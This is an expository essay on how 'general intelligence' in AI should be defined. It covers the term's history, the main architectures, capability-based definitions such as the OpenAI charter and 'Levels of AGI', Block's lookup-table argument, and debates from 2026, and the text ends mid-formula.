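# What "general intelligence" should refer to: language models, symbolic systems or any system that performs

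## The words "general intelligence" and the systems they have named

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do any cognitive task a person can do. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives the common version as a system that would match or exceed human ability "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Most people who work on AI would accept some version of this definition. It does not specify the kind of machine, so a neural network, a set of logical rules and a copy of the brain could all qualify.

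Two people can use the words "general intelligence" and picture very different machines. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Agüera y Arcas pictures a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers first train to predict text. He thinks AGI arrived years ago, "when we started to have language". Predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and he argues that once a model has both, there is no fixed limit to what users can ask of it. Bach pictures a machine that nobody has built. He says a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on a simple query. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would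 learn and reason better.

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether they are general. Agüera y Arcas separates a system's range of tasks from its level of performance, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs were barely articulate but general. Bach includes efficient learning in the meaning of "general", so a system that needs the whole internet to learn does not qualify, however many tasks it can do afterwards.

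Philosophers of language distinguish a term's extension, which is the set of things it is true of, from its meaning, which determines that set. Terms with different meanings can share an extension, as in the stock example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". "AGI" presents the opposite problem, because people use the same term with different extensions. If two people disagree about whether a machine is AGI, either they mean different things by the term or one of them is wrong about the machine. If they agree on all the facts about the machine, they mean different things by the term.

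The name for a set of systems can also change while the set stays the same. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out that, until there is a new legal definition, the new word covers exactly what federal law already counted as artificial intelligence.

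### What the words have named

"General intelligence" began as a term about people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In the simplest version of the model, a person's score on a test is their *g*, multiplied by a weight for how heavily the test draws on it, plus an ability specific to that test. The weights come from correlations between tests across many people, so *g* describes how people differ from one another. A single machine's scores contain no correlation to explain, so the model assigns no *g* to it.

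Psychologists never settled what *g* is. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan's view that intelligence tests reflect current cultural values and conditions. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She reasons that abilities compete with each other. For example, young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly and flexibly but make them poor long-term planners. The idea of general intelligence is also hard to apply to other species. Ben Goertzel (2023) remarks in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that animal psychology has no clear way to decide whether cats or dogs are smarter.

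*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) applied the word "general", previously used for people, to a program. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation. The program kept its knowledge of a particular problem separate from its strategy for solving problems, and "general" referred to the strategy, which stayed the same when the problem changed. The program proved theorems and solved puzzles but never solved real-world problems. The present use of "general" excludes a program like this, which applies a general method to only a narrow range of problems.

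The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud worried about a war machine that could run itself, and his definition reflects that concern. Advanced artificial general intelligence would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needed a human mind. It did not have to imitate the brain or be conscious, but it had to be able to replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. This is close to a definition by ability, although the "complexity and speed" condition applies to the machine rather than its work. OpenAI's 2018 charter has no such condition and defines artificial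 general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Gubrud's phrase did not spread at the time. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". The editors objected to the rival phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. They liked the new term's echo of *g*, but Goertzel was less happy with "general", because every real system will be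 better at some problems than at others. The book came out in 2005 and a conference series followed.

For this community the term marked a research programme. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it expressed frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone else's aims were frivolous. (She adds that some of that narrow work later helped machine intelligence along.)

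The systems the community had in mind looked little like a chatbot. Goertzel sorts them into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and "universal" approaches. A universal approach starts from an agent that would be optimal with unlimited computing power and tries to scale it down. The best-known example is AIXI, a formal agent defined by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Pei Wang built a reasoning system called NARS on the idea that intelligence is adaptation with limited resources, and Goertzel co-designed OpenCog, which combines symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods. Neural networks counted as emergentist, meaning that abstract thought was expected to arise from their low-level dynamics. In 2015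 Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely emergentist system. In 2023 he conceded that part of this was no longer true, because LLMs handled complex language quite well.

Most of that community also held what Goertzel calls the core AGI hypothesis, that building a broad intelligence is qualitatively different from building a narrow one. Researchers who came to AGI through the recent success of deep learning tend to expect that gradually improving present networks will produce it. This disagreement also affects what "AGI" refers to, which is a later stage of the industry's current work unless the hypothesis is right. In that case, "AGI" refers to a separate project, and an ordinary AI product is the wrong place to look for it.

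After 2020 the industry's products became the main candidates. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that the LLM GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI was already here, and researchers at Google DeepMind graded ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". The machines had changed a great deal by then, and so had the requirement. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world and narrowed to cognitive tasks, then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. An LLM is far better suited to that requirement than to Minsky's. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive both spoke of AGI as having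 arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither specified a definition or a test.

### How each kind of system produces an answer

A symbolic system applies explicit rules to explicit, structured expressions. The General Problem Solver worked by means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses an operation known to reduce differences of that type. If the goal is to have a parcel in another city, the difference is one of place, and driving a van reduces it. If the van has no fuel, getting fuel becomes the new goal, and the process repeats until it reaches a step that is possible now. People can inspect every step, but someone has to write the knowledge down. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a medical program of the 1970s whose makers transcribed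 hundreds of if-then rules from doctors and lost whatever the doctors could not put into words. Newell and Simon went on to claim that symbol manipulation underlies all intelligence, which they called the physical symbol system hypothesis.

A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of memory, perception, decision and learning modules, meant to support a whole mind. One example, ACT-R, grew out of the psychologist John Anderson's earlier theory, ACT\*. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) explains that the central unit of ACT\* is the production rule, an if-then pair. He added a notion of strength to account for why performance varies and improves with practice. When an ACT-R model adds 3 and 4, one rule matches the goal of adding two digits and requests a fact from long-term memory. Memory returns "3 + 4 = 7", faster or slower depending on how active that fact is, and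 a second rule writes down the answer. ACT-R, Soar and Sigma have enough in common that researchers have drawn up a "standard model" of the mind from them, which Goertzel describes. The model has a short-term working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and procedures, and a cycle that selects one action at a time, roughly every 50 milliseconds in people. It has no separate planning module; longer behaviour comes from many cycles in a row.

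A neurosymbolic system combines learned networks with explicit symbolic operations. GPT-4 connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates by explicit rules, is a loosely joined example. GPT-4 turns a user's question into a formal query, Wolfram Alpha works out the result, and GPT-4 puts the result into a sentence. ERNIE joins the two much more tightly. It is a transformer, the type of network inside GPT-4, trained to draw on a structured graph of facts.

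An LLM on its own produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes all the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Written out, the probability of a whole text is a product over its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training adjusts a language model's billions of numerical weights until it predicts its training text well, and nobody writes it a rule for adding 3 and 4. Developers usually train it further with feedback and reinforcement learning, and then the weights stay fixed. "Just predicting the next token" accurately describes the mechanism but doesn't establish how much a model can do. Transformer notes that models have had to build complex representations of language to predict as well as they do.

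A world-model agent has an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, compresses camera input into an abstract state and predicts the next state rather than individual pixels. A robot can use such a model to predict the results of several possible movements, then carry out the one whose result is closest to its goal. A robot using V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to extend the approach to causes and effects beyond the physical world. For now, this kind of planning works on fairly short, specific tasks.

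### Network, cognitive organisation, deployed system

Speakers use "architecture" to mean the organisation that stays fixed while the contents change, but they apply the word at different levels, so these families do not all answer the same question. ChatGPT as it ran on GPT-4 in 2023, for example, fits a description at every level.

| Level | What stays fixed | What changes | ChatGPT in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
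| Network | The layers and the connections between them | The weights, during training | A transformer |
| Cognitive organisation | Which memories exist and how control passes between them | What the memories hold | One stream of text serves as working memory; knowledge sits in weights that stay the same during a conversation |
| Deployed system | The model, the interface, the tools and the software that joins them | Conversations, files, results from tools | A model tuned for dialogue behind a chat page, with optional tools such as Wolfram Alpha |

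The levels can vary independently. Soar's designers specify its cognitive organisation, but its core contains no neural network, so there is little point in asking whether that core is a transformer. Later versions added neural networks for perception and action, which makes Soar both a cognitive architecture and a neurosymbolic system. V-JEPA 2 contains transformers but is not a language model.

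Arguments about LLMs often shift between levels, such as from the network to the product built around it. "Transformers are unreliable at long multiplication" is a claim about a network, and a product that passes the problem to a calculator can still get it right. In 2023 Goertzel objected that many weaknesses of LLMs came from what their cognitive organisation lacked, but he accepted that an LLM might be a significant part of a future AGI. He therefore had to say when a product with added components stops being an LLM system. He counted it as one as long as the LLM coordinates the other components and supplies most of the intelligence. He admitted that borderline cases could stretch the category until it meant nothing. The admission is fair, because judging what supplies "most of the intelligence" requires a way of dividing intelligence among components, and he did not offer one.

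### Usage, recommendation and feasibility

The sentence "An LLM is not AGI, because it has no world model" can be read in three ways, whether or not its premise is true. If it is a report on how people use the term, it is wrong, because plenty of informed people apply "AGI" to LLMs. If it is a recommendation to reserve the term for systems with world models, it needs a reason why the restriction would be useful. If it is a prediction that a system without a world model will fall short on certain tasks, it can be checked by naming the tasks and testing such systems on them. People tend to switch between these readings in the middle of an argument.

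People now use "general intelligence" to refer to different things, so a survey of usage won't yield a single referent. Infobae finds at least three uses: a system that does well-specified tasks under supervision, one that people could leave to work unsupervised, and one that surpasses everyone. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

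What the term should refer to depends on what people need it for. Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation can fit every definition of AGI, so a legislator has to choose one, and that choice determines which systems the law covers. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the DeepMind grading, wanted a practical and empirical definition, so she considered what systems do and set aside how they do it, though she did not think the "how" was unimportant. A researcher trying to explain human thought might reasonably choose to consider how systems work.

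Which kind of system could reach the ability is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether people agree to call LLMs "AGI". METR reports that some researchers expect a few more years of scaling computing power, data and parameters to be enough, while others expect to need fundamentally new approaches. LeCun has said that scaling LLMs alone will not produce human-level AI. The publication Transformer takes the sceptics seriously but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

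This last question can't be answered until someone specifies the ability. Goertzel's list of meanings of AGI includes having roughly the same sort of general intelligence as people and generalising to contexts very different from any seen before. A system might meet the first description, as far as anyone could tell, and fail the second. In 2023 Goertzel saw substantial differences between LLMs and human minds, and he also denied that LLMs could generalise in the second sense. He called them "closed-scope" because they could do a huge range of tasks that already had examples on the internet, whereas people keep inventing tasks that nobody knew how to do a century earlier. Researchers can test whether later models still fit that description only because it concerns what a system can do. Under an architecture-neutral definition, which mentions only abilities or how efficiently a system learns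 them, any kind of machine could qualify, depending on its test results. If the definition also requires a certain internal process, such as a world model, a system without it can't qualify however well it scores.

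## Defining general intelligence by what a system can do

If general intelligence is defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it is built, people who disagree about how minds work can still agree on whether a machine has it, provided they agree on a test. To do that, they have to settle which tasks count, how well a system must do them and which people to compare it with. The two best-known definitions of this kind leave much of that unspecified.

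### The OpenAI Charter and "Levels of AGI"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or their economic value. If a system outperforms people at 60 of an economy's 100 tasks, but those 60 earn only 30% of all wages, it outperforms them at most work by number of tasks but not by value. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. It is also unclear whether physical work counts, although *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) takes the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it doesn't.

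Morris and colleagues have two further concerns about the charter. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear economic value. Legal or social reasons might also keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, so a definition based on economic value can make whether a system counts as AGI depend on whether it is deployed. The charter separately requires a system to be "highly autonomous", and a system that answered every question well, but only when asked, might not meet that condition.

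heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the newer principles that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in 2026 as less concerned with a future AGI and more with the present, though OpenAI's *our principles* still refers to "other AGI efforts".

Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who graded ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them, including "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is interesting, but what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects. Under this principle, an AGI does not have to be conscious or understand things as people do. In a footnote, they allow that better methods for studying the inside of a network may produce measures of process that future definitions could use.

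They grade systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in September 2023 |
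|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

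Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the closest match to most earlier definitions. Such a system must perform "at least at the 50th percentile for skilled adult humans on most cognitive tasks". To see what is missing, let *T* be the set of cognitive tasks, and let *pᵢ(S)* be the percentile that system *S* reaches among skilled adults on task *i*. Then *S* is a Competent AGI if

(number of tasks *i* in *T* with *pᵢ(S)* ≥ 50) / (number of tasks in *T*) > θ

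where θ is the share that counts as "most". Morris and colleagues fix the 50 and leave *T* and θ for later. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. Their hints about θ do not quite agree. "Most" suggests a little over half, but when they discuss testing they expect the pass mark to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. A system that reaches the median on 70 tasks out of 100 is a Competent AGI if θ is 50% and isn't if θ is 90%.

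Comparing systems with skilled adults has the odd consequence that hardly any individual person is a Competent AGI if *T* contains many specialist tasks. For example, a lorry driver who speaks one language would do far worse than the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median programmer at programming.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses definitions of AGI against a set of criteria. It gives "Levels of AGI" only partial credit for testability, because that paper lists requirements for future benchmarks but doesn't supply a test that someone could run. It also finds no procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. This seems fair, since Morris and colleagues themselves say they are clarifying what a benchmark should measure.

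Some of the same researchers have since begun to fill the gap. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) still focus on what a system accomplishes, and they divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They think earlier proposals, including the score Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put forward in 2025, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

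Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This removes the problem of the lorry driver, who could easily be at the median of that group. The comparison gives the system a percentile for each of ten faculties. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. As of March 2026, they had profiled only hypothetical systems, and they reported large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

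### The functionalist argument

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that a machine with a perfect profile is intelligent. Defenders of definitions by ability usually appeal to functionalism, the view that a system should be judged by what it does and not by what it is made of.

An early version is Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), which listed five ways in which the LLMs of the day were already general: topics, tasks, media, languages and "instructability". Instructability meant that a user could describe a new task, or show a few examples, and the model would attempt it without further training. They gave this property special weight because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training text to any task that someone can describe. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but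 is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Morris and colleagues replied that a system needs performance as well as generality. They class a model that can write code or do mathematics but often makes mistakes as only an Emerging AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also sorted criticisms into two kinds. A "prescriptive" critic requires an AGI both to pass a test and to be built a certain way. An "empirical" critic doubts that a system built a certain way will ever pass the test. They rejected prescriptive criticism, arguing that passing the test should be sufficient, and that if it isn't, people should improve the test. They took empirical criticism more seriously, but thought that a machine passing a well-constructed test was enough to answer it.

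The fullest recent statement is a comment in *Nature*, published in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that LLMs already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour.
2. The attribution does not depend on what a person is made of, or on how that person's brain works.
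3. The same standard should apply to machines.
4. Some machines meet the standard.

If all four are true, some machines have general intelligence.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy news post, quotes Chen and colleagues' case for starting from behaviour. They argue that nobody looks inside another person's head to verify understanding; "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". To separate intelligence from the body, they imagine an alien who communicates only by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. Most people would call both intelligent. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

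Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes a view of general intelligence in which a system can make mistakes, and can lack some abilities, since nobody can do everything. It doesn't have to surpass people. Nor does it have to work like a person, because the human brain is only one form of cognitive architecture.

For the claim that some machines meet the standard, Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence:

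- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the leading LLMs of early 2026 had reached the expert tier. They did not count the lack of revolutionary discoveries against the models, because few people make any. For the lowest tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 Turing test at the University of California San Diego in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people.

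The standard is fairly loose. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes the comment's definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Clear cases determine what is sufficient. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, but there is no exact line between them. Since an ordinary person is a clear case, this standard is much lower than the one for a Competent AGI, at least if the latter includes many specialist tasks. Researchers who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree about whether it is AGI because they use different standards.

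Chen and colleagues don't use one wording consistently, as Daniel Story noticed in the thread at Daily Nous. They begin with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then reject the requirement that it have a body as biased towards humans. But their opening definition already uses humans as the standard. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, the alien on the radio may fail it, however intelligent it is. Chen and colleagues could exclude physical tasks, as the DeepMind researchers do, but they would have to explain why motor control isn't cognitive.

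They also reject efficient learning as a requirement, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Joscha Bach would disagree, and so would François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The chess example leaves open whether "general" should describe the skills a system has or its capacity to acquire others, and learning speed is relevant to that capacity.

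Patrick Lin complained in the same thread that the argument seemed to depend on behaviourism, and the name "functionalist" does obscure the difference between the two views. In philosophy, functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever has a certain causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. Neurons or silicon could fill the role, but the organisation inside the system matters. Behaviourism about intelligence considers only what a system does or could do. The four premises are compatible with either view, because behaviour might be evidence of intelligence or all that intelligence consists of.

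### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone. He first made the behaviourist's position as strong as he could. The result of a simple Turing test depends on how gullible the judge is. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge from the behaviourist's definition, so that a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

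The machine works as follows.

1. A large team lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and so much time.
2. The team keeps the conversations in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To make them convincing, it might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
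4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on for the hour.

Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of as a reply to that exact conversation.

He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Block denies that an intelligent machine must therefore think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. If psychologists then found that Martian minds used quite different mechanisms, he argues, it would be chauvinism to decide that Martians weren't intelligent after all. Block excludes only one way of producing behaviour, so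 Chen and colleagues can keep their claim that human cognitive architecture is unnecessary. But if Block is right, they can't claim that internal processing never matters.

Learning how a person produces their behaviour can change our judgement of them, too. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He does this by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know this, we stop treating his play as evidence that he is good at chess. So although people normally judge one another by behaviour, other evidence could also count.

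*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious candidate for such behaviour is that the machine can't discuss this morning's news, because its programmers finish their work before the conversation starts. Block considers this and answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either.

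Another response is to accept the result. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, but Morris and colleagues explicitly set aside whether an AGI thinks, so they could call a big enough table an AGI and say that AGI, in their sense, doesn't require a mind. This is consistent, but it makes the "intelligence" in the name misleading. Chen and colleagues would find this response harder to adopt, because they claim that LLMs have the general intelligence people have.

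### Why the size matters

The machine could never fit in the universe. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then create new branches, but on the same assumptions that still leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ of them.

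This doesn't matter for Block's purpose, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made the same point about Chen and colleagues' opening definition. He added that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good outputs without being bigger than the visible universe. That follows only if LLMs are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

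If behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, the size of the lookup tree matters a great deal. By Block's numbers, a tree of 10³⁰ replies, far more than anyone could store today, would cover the judge's first two sentences but have no reply to most possible third ones. If a real machine gives sensible answers for an hour to questions its makers couldn't have foreseen, it can't be looking up the whole conversation. It must have some way to produce replies that nobody wrote for it. Block's argument therefore defeats the claim that intelligence is nothing but a capacity for sensible behaviour, but it does little to weaken the inference from a real machine's behaviour to its intelligence.

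The strength of this inference depends on the questions, though. Block points out that people in a long Turing test would get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine that only had to match most people might get by with a modest number of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks. A friendly chat of a few minutes therefore supports the claim of general intelligence much less than an hour of hard questions from someone trying to find what the system can't do.

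### Do compact storage and new tasks bring mechanism back in?

An obvious repair is to limit the resources a system can use. Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with an amended definition, which requires a system to respond sensibly "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search". The table fails this condition, which rules out any method where each additional step multiplies the resources needed, for example by ten.

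Block calls the repair a surrender because the definition now includes a condition on the internal process. He is right that it does, since the judge can't tell from the conversation how much a system stores. But the condition is very weak. It excludes the giant table and still admits neural networks, rule-based programs and Martians. The amended definition is no longer purely behavioural, but it remains neutral between almost all the architectures proposed for AGI.

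Block also finds the condition hard to state. If "averts" means that a system postpones the explosion long enough to pass the test, a more compact version of his table might meet the condition when the test is short. If it means that the system avoids the explosion altogether, people might not meet the condition, since human thinking may also depend on problems staying small enough.

Block's other counterexample is a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body and uses the result to control a robot. The same apparatus could do this for an hour or a decade, so it avoids a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks the computer isn't intelligent, because it calculates trajectories and doesn't think about philosophy or anything else the person thinks about. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the simulated particles interact in the same pattern as those in a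 thinking brain, and a functionalist would expect the same pattern to produce the same thoughts. Block admits that his argument here is incomplete.

A test on new tasks that doesn't mention storage fails to exclude Block's complete table. Suppose a judge invents a card game, explains the rules and asks for a move ten minutes later. A program with a fixed set of answers will normally fail, but Block's table will pass because its programmers have already written out that very conversation, including the rules and a good move.

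"New" can therefore mean new to the world, as when the judge invents a task that day, or new to the system, which depends on what the system contains. Only success at tasks that are new to the system shows that it can generalise. For a machine of realistic size the two meanings nearly coincide, since nobody could have stored answers to everything a judge might invent. They differ when an "invented" task closely resembles something in the training data. This is why Burnell and colleagues want private test questions. A system that has already seen the solutions can score well without being generally intelligent. They remain neutral about mechanism, as they claim, but they need to know something about the system's history to interpret a score.

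### Objections from 2026

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In his view, only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind generates behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so intelligence has no rival as an explanation of what people do. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. Vannacci holds that this principle is enough to explain what LLMs do without mentioning intelligence, so establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

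Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, disagrees about how much people know. He told Johnson that although researchers have built highly capable systems, "we do not understand why we were successful", and that they lack a detailed account of how the abilities emerged. Token prediction alone doesn't explain why one model solves a new geometry problem while another with the same objective fails.

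Even a complete explanation of a machine's behaviour would do little to support Vannacci's argument. A calculator can add even though engineers fully understand how it works. If neuroscientists traced every human remark to the firing of neurons, few people would conclude that humans had stopped being intelligent. Vannacci can reply that humans still count because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but his condition for machines is still too strong. Although he accepts that AGI is possible in principle, his condition would exclude any machine whose behaviour its designers could fully explain, whatever the machine did.

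Maudlin gives a better version of the objection in a comment at Daily Nous. Inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, which should use everything we know. A quick look is usually enough to tell that an apple in a shop is real, but not once we learn that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that another person has a human brain and isn't reading answers off a phone, but we don't know anything comparable about an LLM.

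This affects the premise that machines should be held to the same standard as people. Chen and colleagues are right that machines shouldn't have to be more able than people to count as generally intelligent. But the same test result can be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged in 2023. When a person passes a well-constructed law exam, we assume they can handle a range of related questions. That assumption is less safe for a model, which may have been trained narrowly for that kind of exam.

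Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on this weakness in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that success on benchmarks, even many of them, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers often train on similar material. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people and then did the same with new photographs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the training context.

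The most interesting evidence from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is a comparison of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the input explicitly signalled the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a difference in process that matching outputs had concealed. But the difference appears in the outputs when confidence is compared as well as ratings, so it supports making tests of behaviour more thorough rather than giving them up.

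Their wider complaint is also about what a system does, since they want robustness, reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions and autonomous pursuit of goals. They argue that LLMs fall short mainly to dispute the claim that some machines already meet the standard. Their criticism concerns the models of early 2026, so others can test it again on later ones.

They also cite evidence of modest economic effects, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This evidence is weaker, since a firm can be slow to use a system that is able to do the work. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it.

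They disagree more deeply about autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could give accurate answers without ever starting a conversation. Will Conner, at Daily Nous, found this argument much too hasty. He thinks it's plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals in new situations, and the example of a clever oracle doesn't show that its intelligence is general. The charter's definition would also exclude the oracle, because it covers only "highly autonomous" systems. Test results can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which abilities to test.

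Salvaggio objects that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Turing proposed conversation as a sign of thought when no machine could hold one. Developers have since optimised LLMs to produce text that looks human, so conversation is now much weaker evidence of thought.

A little probability theory makes the point clearer. Let *G* be the claim that a system has general ability, and *E* the fact that it passed a test. Then

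P(G | E) / P(not G | E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not G)]

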